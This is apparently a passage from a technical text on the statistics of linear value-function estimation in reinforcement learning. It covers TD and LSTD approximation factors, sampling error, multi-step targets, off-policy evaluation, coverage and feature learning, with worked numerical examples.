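With a single feature we can calculate how large the gap can be. Scale φ so that its mean square is 1, and let ρ be the average of φ(s)φ(s′) over transitions. This is the feature's one-step autocorrelation, and it is close to 1 if the feature changes slowly along the agent's path. The TD equation becomes (1 − γρ)w = E[φ(s)r]. Substituting r = V − γPV and V = w⋆φ + ε gives

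w − w⋆ = −γE[φ(s)ε(s′)]/(1 − γρ).

The gap thus depends on how well the feature now predicts the misfit one step later. To bound this correlation, let φ⁻(s′) be the average value of the feature one step before the agent reached s′. Then E[φ(s)ε(s′)] is the average of φ⁻ε. The mean square of φ⁻ is at most 1, and its component along φ is ρ. Only the rest of φ⁻ can correlate with ε, because ε is perpendicular to φ, and the mean square of that rest is at most 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared gap is at most γ²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − γρ)² times the approximation error, so the approximation factor is at most

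1 + γ²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − γρ)².

| Autocorrelation ρ | Factor, γ = 0.9 | Factor, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.4 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero shows that the factor is largest at ρ = γ, where it equals the general bound, 1/(1 − γ²). A feature with ρ = 1 never changes along the agent's path, so it can't predict any change in the misfit.

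A one-way loop of 44 states almost reaches the bound. Suppose γ = 0.99, the only feature is a cosine wave with one cycle around the loop, and the rewards make V the matching sine wave, with both waves scaled to a mean square of 1. The waves are perpendicular, so the best weight is 0 and the approximation error is 1. The feature's autocorrelation is cos(2π/44) = 0.990, almost equal to γ.

The rewards that produce this V are nearly proportional to the feature, with a coefficient of −0.141. The agent soon reaches the other side of the loop, where the rewards have the opposite sign. TD instead sums the rewards as if they faded slowly, because it treats the feature as keeping 99% of its value at each step. This gives a weight of −0.141/(1 − 0.98) = −7.0. The TD prediction is a wave seven times as tall as V and a quarter of a cycle out of phase. Its squared error is 50.2, while predicting zero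 everywhere would give an error of 1.

### Eigenvector features

The one-feature formula gives the worst case over all the ways the agent's movement might act outside the span of the feature. If we know the mean square m of φ⁻, we can replace 1 − ρ² by m − ρ² to get the exact worst case over rewards for that environment. For the indicator feature on the ring, ρ is 0 and m is 1/2, so the largest possible factor over all rewards is 1.41, compared with 1.81 from ρ alone and 5.26 from the general bound. For the ring's actual reward, the factor is 1.29.

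If P is symmetric and the feature is one of its eigenvectors, the factor is exactly 1. Reversing time doesn't change the process in this case, so φ⁻ = Pφ = ρφ. No part of φ⁻ is perpendicular to φ, and the gap is zero. The argument extends to any number of eigenvectors f₁ to fₖ with eigenvalues α₁ to αₖ, since

⟨fⱼ, Pε⟩ = ⟨Pfⱼ, ε⟩ = αⱼ⟨fⱼ, ε⟩ = 0.

The misfit stays perpendicular to the features after one step, so TD converges to the best prediction ΠV.

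The choice of features therefore affects the approximation factor as well as the approximation error. The top singular vectors of Ψ minimise the approximation error for an unknown reward, and under symmetric dynamics they also have the lowest possible factor. Without symmetry, the TD solution can differ from the best approximation even when the feature is an eigenvector of P, because the time-reversed transition matrix may map that eigenvector to a function that is not a multiple of it.

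### Many features, and why the factor can be unavoidable

For k features, use the rescaled vectors u(s), for which u(s)u(s)ᵀ averages to the identity, and let M be γ times the average of u(s)u(s′)ᵀ. Mou and colleagues prove that the approximation factor is at most

α(M, γ) = 1 + λ_max((I − M)⁻¹(γ²I − MMᵀ)(I − M)⁻ᵀ),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Each piece has a counterpart in the one-feature formula. The matrix γ²I − MMᵀ limits how much of the misfit can return to the span in one step, and (I − M)⁻¹ is the amplification from bootstrapping. If M is symmetric, α(M, γ) is the largest value that the one-feature formula takes when ρ is an eigenvalue of M divided by γ.

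Yu and Bertsekas earlier derived the exact worst-case factor over rewards, which equals 1 when the features are eigenvectors and the dynamics are symmetric. But this factor depends on P outside the span of the features, and estimating it can take about as many samples as there are states. α(M, γ) is much easier to estimate because M has only k² entries, but it can be too large. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.99 and γ = 0.99, it is 50, although the true factor is 1.

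Mou and colleagues compared these factors for random walks on two kinds of random graphs, using random features. On a graph of 2,813 states whose links did not depend on distance, the factors were small with 1,000 features at every discount they tried. On a graph of 2,338 states that linked only nearby points, they used two features, and α(M, γ) was up to about ten times the exact worst case. An older bound by Yu and Bertsekas was several orders of magnitude larger still.

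They also prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller factor from the same kind of data. Their result covers fixed-point problems that share the same M and have an approximation error of at most A. If the number of states is well above n², any method that outputs a weighted sum of the features has a worst-case error of nearly α(M, γ) × A or more. For a narrower class containing only genuine reward processes, they show that 1/(1 − γ²) is the best possible worst-case factor up to a constant.

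The lower bounds assume that the agent sees n separate transitions, so they don't contradict the factor of 1 for least squares on Monte Carlo returns. With more than n² states, two sampled transitions are unlikely to share a state, so the agent can't join them into longer runs. It learns how the features change in one step but almost nothing about how the misfit evolves. If there are many more samples than states, the agent can estimate V in every state and project the result, which brings the factor close to 1. When the number of states grows faster than n but slower than n², the lower bound still holds up to a constant factor.

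### Sampling error around the fixed point

The derivation for Monte Carlo returns carries over to LSTD with two changes. The TD error δ at the fixed point replaces the noise and misfit, and (I − M)⁻¹ multiplies the result. For n independent transitions, the leading term of the average sampling error is

trace((I − M)⁻¹ Σ (I − M)⁻ᵀ)/n,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of u(s)δ. Mou and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for a version of TD that averages the weights from the second half of its updates. They measure the noise by adding separate covariances for the rewards and the transitions. A matching lower bound shows that, up to a constant, no method can estimate the fixed point more accurately over all problems close to the given one.

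If the features are eigenvectors of a symmetric P, then I − M is diagonal with entries 1 − γαⱼ. These are the reciprocals of the singular values τⱼ of Ψ, so the leading term becomes

(1/n) Σⱼ τⱼ² Var(uⱼ(s)δ).

The features that capture most of V therefore also have the noisiest weights under TD. Once the agent has included them, adding features with small singular values adds little estimation error. In Monte Carlo regression, by contrast, every feature adds about σ²/n to this error, whatever its singular value.

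The table shows the effect on the ring, where the gap is zero for all three feature sets. The number of observed steps is n. For the Monte Carlo column, we assume independent runs of 50 steps, each giving one return.

| Features | Approximation error | TD sampling error | Monte Carlo estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1423 | 18.8/n | 34/n |
| Constant and contrast between states 1 and 3 | 0.0173 | 16.4/n | 52/n |
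| All four | 0 | 10.4/n | 107/n |

Under TD, adding features reduces both estimation and approximation error. The contrast adds only 0.06/n of its own noise, and it makes predictions more consistent from one step to the next, which reduces the TD errors that affect the constant's weight. Using all four features on the ring is therefore best once the sample is large enough for the leading formula to hold, whereas with Monte Carlo returns the best number depended on the sample size.

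This advantage is smaller when many singular values are large. It also depends on the source of the noise. If the rewards had a large random component with the same variance in every state, the three extra features together would increase the TD sampling error, but only by about 2%.

### A finite-sample bound for LSTD

The leading formula is an average for large samples. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2010; journal article 2012) gives a guarantee for n states along a single run. It changes LSTD slightly by treating the value after the last observed state as zero. The sample version of the projected update then always brings predictions closer together, so a fixed point exists even when the sample doesn't determine all the weights.

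Let ‖x‖ₙ² be the average of x² over the visited states, A_n the smallest value of ‖Φw − V‖ₙ² over all weights, L a bound on the absolute value of every feature, and ν the smallest positive eigenvalue of (1/n)Σᵢφ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed probability of failure,

‖Φŵ − V‖ₙ ≤ √(A_n/(1 − γ²)) + (γVmaxL/(1 − γ)) √(k/ν) (√(8 log(2k/δ)/n) + 1/n).

The first term is the bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, applied to the visited states. The second comes from noise in the targets. If we insert the true V into the one-step target, the target's error is γ times the difference between the next state's value and the mean of that value. Each error has mean zero given the past, so we can bound their sum with Azuma's inequality even though the states depend on each other.

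The argument also holds without a stationary distribution. Lazaric and colleagues give the example of a process that only moves right along a line. The agent never returns to a state, but LSTD can still learn the values of the visited states because the shared weights combine noisy information from distant parts of the run.

The constants are large. For the constant feature on the ring with 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the second term is 4.9, while the actual sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The difference arises mostly because the proof bounds each target error only by 2γVmax = 18, while none exceeds 0.45 on the ring.

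Lazaric and colleagues also cover unvisited states by assuming that the process's dependence on its past decays exponentially and by clipping predictions to the range of possible values. The noise part of the squared error then falls like 1/n, ignoring logarithms. With unlimited data, their bound on the distance is 4√2 times Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's, which is a factor of 32 in squared error.

### Multi-step targets and TD(λ)

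An agent that observes whole runs can delay bootstrapping. A K-step target adds K discounted observed rewards to the discounted prediction for the state reached. TD(λ) averages the targets for all K, with weights (1 − λ)λᴷ⁻¹. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and the method approaches Monte Carlo as λ approaches 1.

Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, describe both families by an effective discount γ̄, the total weight on bootstrapped predictions in the target. It is γᴷ for K steps and γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ) for TD(λ). The derivation of the Tsitsiklis–Van Roy bound works unchanged with γ̄ in place of γ. The table gives the resulting bounds for γ = 0.99 and the exact factors for the 44-state loop.

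| Method | Effective discount | Bound on the factor | Factor on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.990 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| TD(0.5) | 0.980 | 25.5 | 13.2 |
| TD(0.9) | 0.908 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-step TD | 0.904 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the loop, ten observed steps take the agent nearly a quarter of the way round, far enough for the rewards to show that the feature is not persistent.

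The usual account is that a longer look-ahead reduces the approximation factor but adds noise, because each target contains more random rewards and transitions. Duan and Wainwright find many cases in which the sampling error doesn't increase. For k features and one run of n steps, their bound on the squared sampling error is of order

(k/n) × (σ_K² + t_mix × b²)/(1 − γ̄)²,

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the features. Here σ_K² measures the randomness of the target, b² is the mean squared Bellman error at the fixed point for that target, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the process forgets where it started.

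A longer look-ahead increases σ_K² but reduces 1/(1 − γ̄)², the amplification from bootstrapping. If the features represent V almost exactly, b² is negligible and the two effects offset each other, so the bound is about the same for every K and λ. It is also the same as for independent transitions, so the dependence between successive states does not increase it.

If the features leave a large misfit and the process mixes slowly, t_mix × b² can dominate, because the agent stays for a long time in regions where its Bellman errors have the same sign and don't average out. In this case, a longer look-ahead reduces both the amplification and the approximation factor.

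Duan and Wainwright tested look-aheads of 1, 5 and 10 steps with γ = 0.9, averaging over 5,000 simulated runs. With enough samples, the three had similar sampling errors when the misfit was zero or mixing was fast. When the misfit was large and mixing was slow, longer look-aheads were clearly better. For bounded rewards, their theory suggests a look-ahead at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ) or the mixing time, whichever is smaller. But their guarantee requires a minimum sample size that can grow with the look-ahead, so it doesn't cover arbitrarily long look-aheads when the run is short.

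For the constant feature on the ring, the method makes no difference. On one long run, LSTD gives almost the same estimate as averaging overlapping returns, so its sampling error is also about 12.5/n.

*Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)* (2014) proves that LSTD(λ) converges to its own fixed point at a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for every λ between 0 and 1. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Proximal Gradient TD Algorithms* (2020) notes that this bound depends less favourably on k and ν than the earlier bound for one-step LSTD. These upper bounds don't show which method is more accurate on a given problem, because their hidden constants can differ greatly.

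### When TD is more accurate than Monte Carlo

When the agent stores a separate value for every state, TD and Monte Carlo both converge to V and differ only in sampling error, so they can be compared exactly. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo calculate the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors in large samples. TD is never worse in this setting, and its advantage depends on how often runs from different starting states pass through the same later states.

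The main example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Users who click all go to the same checkout page, where some buy. Monte Carlo estimates the value of each version as the fraction of its own users who bought. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the users of all 100 versions.

The gain for a state s is a weighted average, over each state s′ that can follow it (including s itself), of the fraction of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The weight on s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ starting from s, times the variance of the one-step target at s′. Cheikhi and Russo call this average the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient and prove that it equals the limiting ratio of TD's error to Monte Carlo's.

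Suppose 10% of users click and 10% of those who click buy. For one version of the page, the page itself has weight 0.0009 and fraction 1, and checkout has weight 0.009 and fraction 1/100. The weighted average of the fractions is 0.00099/0.0099 = 0.1, so TD reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the users. If each version had its own checkout page, both fractions would be 1 and the two methods would give identical estimates.

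Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a process with 119 layers of five states, in which each run passes through one state per layer. With 2,000 runs, TD's mean squared error for a starting state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two starting states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. When runs from the two states reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for both from there on, so any error in that estimate cancels in the difference. TD's error for a difference depends on how soon the runs can reach a common state, while Monte Carlo's grows with the full length of the run. Accurate differences matter because an agent chooses between actions by comparing their values.

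Pooling is safe only if the shared state contains everything relevant to future rewards. Suppose half of the page versions attract users who buy at checkout 15% of the time, and the other half attract users who buy 5% of the time. The versions' true values are then 0.015 and 0.005, but with a single checkout state TD converges to 0.01 for all of them, so its squared error can't fall below 0.005² = 0.000025. Monte Carlo has no such limit, but its average variance is about 0.0099/m with m users per version, compared with 0.001/m for TD. TD is therefore more accurate up to about 355 users per version, and Monte Carlo is after that.

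Including the page version in the checkout state would remove TD's bias, but it would also remove the pooling that gives TD its whole advantage over Monte Carlo. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an agent should balance reducing bias against preserving pooling when it learns its state representation from data.

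## Data collected under another policy

An agent often has to evaluate one policy, called the target policy, using data recorded under another, for example because running the target policy would be expensive or dangerous. States then appear in the data with different frequencies than they would under the target policy. This mismatch causes errors that more data cannot remove, even in ordinary regression.

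### Least squares on the wrong mix of states

Suppose the agent samples start states with weights μ and observes a return of the target policy from each, but we judge its predictions with different weights ν. With unlimited data, least squares converges to Π_μV, the projection of V under the sampling weights. The best prediction for the evaluation is Π_νV. Both lie in the span of the features, so Pythagoras's theorem under ν gives

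‖Π_μV − V‖²_ν = ‖Π_μV − Π_νV‖²_ν + ‖Π_νV − V‖²_ν.

The last term is the approximation error. The term before it is the limit of the estimation error as n grows, which is no longer zero.

Suppose two states have values 2 and 8, and a single feature equals 1 in the first state and 9 in the second. The agent draws 99% of its samples from the first state, but the evaluation weights both states equally.

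| Choice of weight | w | Error in state 1 | Error in state 2 | Mean squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sampled mix | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 15.25 |
| Best for equal weights | 0.902 | −1.098 | 0.122 | 0.61 |
| A compromise | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The approximation error is 0.61, and the estimation error tends to 14.64. Least squares leaves a large error in state 2 because only 1% of the samples come from there. A weight of 1 would be off by 1 in each state, so its mean squared error would be 1 under any weighting of the states. On the sampled mix, a weight of 1.5 has a lower mean squared error of 0.55.

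Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect misspecification amplification. If some candidate prediction is within e of V in every state, the fitted prediction has a squared error of at most e² under μ, and therefore at most Ce² under ν, where C is the largest ratio ν(s)/μ(s) (50 in the example). Amortila et al. construct cases with only two candidates in which the squared error under ν comes arbitrarily close to Ce².

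If the agent knows the evaluation weights, it can multiply each squared error by ν(s)/μ(s). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this importance weighting to Shimodaira and notes that the mismatch matters mainly when the model is misspecified. If the features can represent V, both projections equal V. In the two-state example, importance weighting recovers the weight 0.902, but the noise part of the estimation error is 49.4σ²/n, compared with σ²/n if the agent had sampled both states equally.

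Amortila and colleagues also give a method that doesn't require knowing ν. It compares each pair of candidates only on samples where their predictions differ by at least 3e, then picks the candidate whose worst comparison is best. In the example, the weights 1 and 1.5 give predictions that differ by 0.5 in state 1 and 4.5 in state 2. With a threshold of 3, the method uses only samples from state 2 and picks the weight 1. The limiting error is of order e² however large C is, but the proof covers only a finite set of candidates.

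### Why the contraction argument fails

Returns recorded under another policy are samples of that policy's values, so the agent can't simply regress on them. Single transitions are easier to reuse, and a standard approach is to keep only those whose action agrees with the target policy. The next state s′ then follows the target policy's matrix P, while s still has the weighting μ of the recorded data. From here on, D, Π and all mean squares use this μ.

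The TD fixed point solves Aw = b, with

A = ΦᵀD(Φ − γPΦ) and b = ΦᵀDr.

The on-policy bound of 1/(1 − γ²) on the approximation factor relied on ‖Px‖ ≤ ‖x‖, which holds if one step of the process leaves the weighting unchanged. Suppose instead that states 1 and 2 both lead to state 2, but only 1% of the samples come from state 2. A function equal to 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 has a mean square of 0.01. Its expected value one step later is 1 from either state, so the mean square becomes 1. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman update multiplies this function's norm by nine instead of shrinking it.

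*The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows how bad the fixed point can be. In its example, each of two states leads to either state with probability 1/2, γ is 0.99, and V is (1, 1.05). The single feature is (1, 1.051), so a weight of 1 gives an error of 0 in state 1 and 0.001 in state 2. The fixed point depends on the share of samples from state 1.

| Share from state 1 | A | TD weight |
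|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (on-policy) | 0.0112 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 0.0006 | 1.31 |
| 0.711 | 0.00002 | 10.5 |
| 0.712 | −0.00003 | −5.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.0100 | 0.961 |

The feature's average next value is 1.0255, or 1.015 after discounting. The discounted value is above the feature's value in state 1 and below its value in state 2, so samples from state 1 contribute negatively to A and samples from state 2 contribute positively. When state 1's share of the samples is about 0.7114, these contributions cancel, A is zero, and the TD weight is infinite.

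In the last row, LSTD gives a reasonable weight because it solves the equation directly. The basic TD algorithm diverges there. Each update changes w on average by a small multiple of b − Aw, which moves w away from the solution because A is negative. Near 0.711, A is still positive and the basic algorithm converges, but to a very inaccurate prediction.

Kolter recovers a guarantee by restricting the sampling weights. If ‖ΠPΦw‖ ≤ ‖Φw‖ for every w, then

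‖v̄ − V‖ ≤ ((1 + γκ)/(1 − γ)) ‖ΠV − V‖,

where κ is the largest value of √(d(s)/μ(s)) divided by the smallest, and d is the target policy's stationary distribution. In the example, the condition allows a share of up to 0.512 from state 1. Kolter's algorithm reweights the samples as little as possible until an estimated version of the condition holds.

Another option is to reweight the transitions to match the target policy's discounted occupancy, the fraction of discounted time it spends in each state. Under these weights, applying P increases a function's mean square by at most a factor of 1/γ, so applying γP multiplies its root mean square by at most √γ. Van der Laan and colleagues use this weighting in a version of their model-selection tournament, but the agent then has to estimate the occupancy ratios.

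### The best achievable approximation factor

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, ask how much of this amplification any method could avoid with unlimited data. They start from an exact formula for the TD weights w̄, which extends the on-policy formula for one feature to many features and any sampling weights:

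w̄ − w⋆ = −γA⁻¹ΦᵀDPε.

Let Σ = ΦᵀDΦ be the second-moment matrix of the features, σ the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), and ‖ΠP‖ the largest factor by which one step followed by a projection can lengthen a function. The approximation factor for squared error is then at most

1 + γ²‖ΠP‖²/σ².

It can be large because sampled states lead to rarely sampled ones, which increases ‖ΠP‖, or because A is nearly singular, as in Kolter's example.

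The lower bound uses two processes that produce identical data. In both, states 1 and 2 lead to state 2, and the only feature is a constant. The first process gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so V is (1, 0). The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 in either state. Suppose γ is 0.9, half the samples come from each state, and the agent observes the feature but not the state (known as aliasing). Then the agent sees a reward of 1 half the time in both processes.

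In the second process, the value is 5 in both states, so the constant feature represents it exactly, and any prediction other than 5 has an infinite approximation factor. In the first process, predicting 5 gives a squared error of 20.5, while the best constant, 0.5, gives 0.25. Therefore, no method can guarantee a factor below 82 on both processes.

Knowing the states helps only if the data include all of them. If state 1 leads to a state that never appears as a starting point in the data, the value of state 1 depends on a reward the agent has never seen. The table gives the best factors possible with unlimited data. The largest error is measured without squaring, and the feature vectors have length at most 1.

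| States in the data | Agent observes | Factor for squared error under μ | Factor for largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some may be missing | States or only features | 1 + γ²‖ΠP‖²/σ² | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min(A) |
| All | Only features | 1 + γ²‖ΠP‖²/σ² | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All | States | 1 | 1 |

LSTD achieves the factors that contain a singular value, and these factors are optimal up to constants when they are large. The agent can achieve a factor of 2/(1 − γ) by treating each distinct feature vector as one state and solving the resulting small model. A factor of 1 requires estimating P and r in every state, which takes far more data than fitting k weights.

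### When linear estimators succeed

If the features can represent V exactly, the misfit is zero, and the formula above gives w̄ = w⋆ if A is invertible. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for LSTD and for fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly regresses one-step targets, computed from the previous fit, on the features.

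Let M = Σ⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ, the matrix of least-squares coefficients for predicting the next features from the current ones. Each round of fitted Q-iteration replaces w with Σ⁻¹b + γMw, so it multiplies the error in w by γM. The iteration converges from every starting point only if all eigenvalues of γM are below 1 in absolute value, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call stability. LSTD requires only the weaker condition that I − γM is invertible.

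In their example, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and the feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Rewards average zero, so V is zero. With 90% of the samples from state 1 and γ = 0.9, γM is 0.9 × 2.2/1.3 = 1.52. Fitted Q-iteration therefore increases any error by about half in every round, while LSTD recovers the correct weight of zero. With the same sampling but γ = 13/22 ≈ 0.59, A is zero, so LSTD fails too.

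When A is singular, some non-zero weight vector z satisfies Az = 0. Adding (I − γP)Φz to the rewards changes the true value function by Φz but leaves b unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that no method based only on Σ, ΦᵀDPΦ and b can find the true value function, even with unlimited data. Knowing P or the second moments of the next features as well wouldn't help, because only the rewards change. The result doesn't rule out methods that use more information about the rewards, such as their correlation with the next features.

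Many earlier guarantees assumed Bellman completeness, which requires that for every prediction Φw, the one-step update r + γPΦw lies in the span of the features. Setting w = 0 shows that the reward must be in the span, so the expected next value of every feature must be too. One-hot features satisfy this condition. Perdomo and colleagues show that Bellman completeness implies stability for any sampling weights that make Σ invertible.

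Adding features can break Bellman completeness. On the four-state ring with the same reward in every state, the constant feature alone is complete. Adding the indicator of state 1 breaks completeness, because the indicator's expected value at the next state is 1/2 from states 2 and 4 but 0 from state 3. No linear combination of the two features can express this, because each feature has the same value in states 2, 3 and 4.

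### Feature-dynamics coverage

Coverage measures how well the recorded data represent what the target policy would encounter. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for LSTD that assumes only that A and Σ are invertible and that the features represent the value function exactly. The paper uses action values, but the argument is the same for state values.

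Suppose the goal is to estimate J, the target policy's average value over a given distribution of start states. Let φ₀ be the average feature vector over these start states, so that J = φ₀ᵀw⋆ and the estimate is φ₀ᵀŵ. The feature-dynamics coverage is

C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹, and smaller values mean better coverage. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ), then for large enough n the error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

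|φ₀ᵀŵ − J| ≤ constant × (Vmax/(1 − γ)) √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n) + terms that shrink faster than 1/√n.

The leading term comes from the noise in the one-step targets. At the true values, the TD error has mean zero in every state and is at most Vmax in absolute value. The error in the estimate is approximately φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ times the average of the product of φ(s) and the TD error. The variance of the estimate's error is therefore at most V²max φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀/n, which equals V²max C_φ/((1 − γ)²n).

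To interpret C_φ, start with φ₀ and repeatedly apply Mᵀ, which predicts the next features from the current ones. If the discounted sum converges, let

ω = (1 − γ)(φ₀ + γMᵀφ₀ + γ²(Mᵀ)²φ₀ + …).

Here ω is the average feature vector that the small linear model predicts along the target policy's path, and C_φ = ωᵀΣ⁻¹ω. Coverage is poor if ω points in a direction in which the recorded features rarely differ from zero.

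With one-hot features, ω is the discounted occupancy, and C_φ is the sum over states of the squared occupancy divided by μ(s). On the ring with γ = 0.9, a walker that starts in state 1 has occupancies of 0.313, 0.237, 0.213 and 0.237. Equal sampling gives C_φ = 1.02. If only 1% of the samples come from state 1 and 33% from each of the others, C_φ rises to 10.3, so achieving the same leading error bound requires about ten times as many samples.

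Earlier analyses often used the smallest singular value of A, but doubling every feature quadruples this value without changing any prediction, while C_φ stays the same. The singular value also doesn't depend on where the policy starts. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves, the policy always starts in state 1, and 99% of the samples come from there. With one-hot features and γ = 0.9, the smallest singular value is 0.001 because state 2 is rarely sampled. But state 2 doesn't affect J, and C_φ is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

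The new measure also agrees with existing ones in special cases. Under Bellman completeness, the linear model predicts the expected next features exactly, so ω is the true average feature vector under the policy's discounted occupancy. If the features group states into blocks, ω is the occupancy in the model whose states are those blocks. Amortila and colleagues also show that C_φ is at most 1 if the features include a constant, the discounted sum for ω converges, and the recorded states, their successors and the start states have the same average feature vector, even if their full distributions differ.

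In this bound, the required sample size and the faster-shrinking terms can still depend on k and the smallest singular value of A. A second bound removes both the sample-size requirement and those terms by computing the coverage from the sample, but it replaces log(1/δ) with k + log(1/δ).

If the features can't represent V exactly, good coverage doesn't ensure an accurate answer. The TD errors at w⋆ then no longer average zero in each state. By the exact formula for w̄ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the resulting error satisfies

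|φ₀ᵀ(w̄ − w⋆)| ≤ (γ√C_φ/(1 − γ)) ‖Pε‖,

and the average misfit over the start states adds to it. Neither ‖Pε‖ nor the misfit at the start has to be small when the approximation error under μ is small. In the aliased process with values 1 and 0, C_φ is 1 whatever the sampling weights, but the approximation factor is 82 with equal sampling. It rises to 8,020 if 99% of the samples come from state 1.

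### Features that keep TD stable

Small approximation error is therefore not enough when the data come from another policy. Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, look for features with which the basic TD algorithm converges. With a small enough step size, its average update converges if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. This condition doesn't involve the reward, but it can depend on which features are used for a given span, so rescaling or mixing them can make TD diverge even though the best prediction and the LSTD solution stay the same.

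The condition is simpler when the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 under μ. Then A = I − γM, so TD is stable if every eigenvalue of M has a real part below 1/γ. If the span is also closed under the transitions, meaning that PΦ = ΦM, each eigenvalue of M is also an eigenvalue of P. The eigenvalues of P are at most 1 in absolute value, so TD is stable for any sampling weights.

As with eigenvectors of P, the fixed point for closed features is the exact value function of the projected reward Πr, so it can still be inaccurate if the features don't represent r. Its largest error is at most the largest entry of |r − Πr| divided by 1 − γ. In the aliased process, the constant feature is closed, but projection replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with 1/2, so the fixed point is 5 in both states. If closed features also represent the reward, they are Bellman complete and their fixed point is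 V.

The top singular vectors of the successor representation minimise the approximation error for an unknown reward, but their span need not be closed under the transition matrix P when the dynamics aren't symmetric. Ghosh and Bellemare instead propose the Schur basis, a sequence of perpendicular vectors whose first k members always span a space closed under P. They compute it by repeatedly applying P to a set of features and making the results perpendicular again. When the dynamics are symmetric and the data is on-policy, the Schur basis coincides with proto-value functions.

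Exact closure can require many features, so they also give a condition for approximate closure. Suppose one step takes any prediction in the span out of it by at most a fraction q of the prediction's length. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, uncorrelated features with mean square 1 are stable when

q < (1 − γ)/(γκ_P),

where κ_P is at least 1 and grows as the eigenvectors become closer to linearly dependent. With γ = 0.99, q must be below about 0.01 even in the best case. The Krylov basis can meet this condition if its k features predict the expected reward k steps ahead well, but only after the agent makes the features uncorrelated.

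Ghosh and Bellemare tested these features on a four-room grid, evaluating a nearly optimal policy with data from a uniformly random one. The singular vectors of the successor representation had low error but were unstable for most small numbers of features. Dropping the destabilising eigenvectors of a symmetrised version of P made TD stable, but discarded information about the reward and permanently raised the error. The Schur basis was stable and had low error, but estimating it accurately took about ten times as many transitions as estimating the singular vectors. The Krylov basis with uncorrelated features performed well on error, stability and ease of estimation, but building it requires knowing the reward.

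## Features that are themselves learned

Singular vectors, Schur vectors and Krylov features all depend on P or r, which an agent has to estimate. A neural network trains its features together with its weights. In both cases the features depend on the sample, which adds a source of error and can invalidate the formulas for estimation error.

### The error from learning features

Let Π be the projection onto the features the agent is trying to learn, such as the top k singular vectors of the successor representation Ψ, and let Π̂ be the projection onto the features Φ̂ it actually learns. The error of the fitted prediction is then

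Φ̂ŵ − V = (Φ̂ŵ − Π̂V) + (Π̂ − Π)V + (ΠV − V).

The term Φ̂ŵ − Π̂V is the error from fitting the weights, and ΠV − V is the approximation error of the intended features. The new term, (Π̂ − Π)V, is the feature-learning error.

For a given dataset, Pythagoras's theorem still splits the excess risk into ‖Φ̂ŵ − Π̂V‖² and ‖Π̂V − V‖². But the second term, the approximation error, is now random, and more data can reduce it. It generally can't be split exactly into the squared feature-learning error and the squared approximation error of the intended features, because those two errors need not be orthogonal.

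Learning features and fitting their weights from the same sample can also increase estimation error. Suppose the agent has ten returns from each state of the four-state ring, all with variance 1, and learns a single feature whose value in each state is the average return from that state. Fitting the weight to the same returns gives exactly 1, so the prediction for each state is its average return. The expected excess risk is 4/40 = 0.1, because the agent has fitted four numbers even though it has only one feature.

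How this error splits depends on V. For the ring's actual value function, about 0.075 is approximation error, because noise tilts the feature away from V, and about 0.025 is estimation error. If the rewards are random with mean zero, V is zero and any feature represents it exactly, so the whole 0.1 is estimation error. That is four times the formula's kσ²/n for one feature, because the feature here consists of the noise itself, while the formula assumes that the noise averages to zero when multiplied by the feature.

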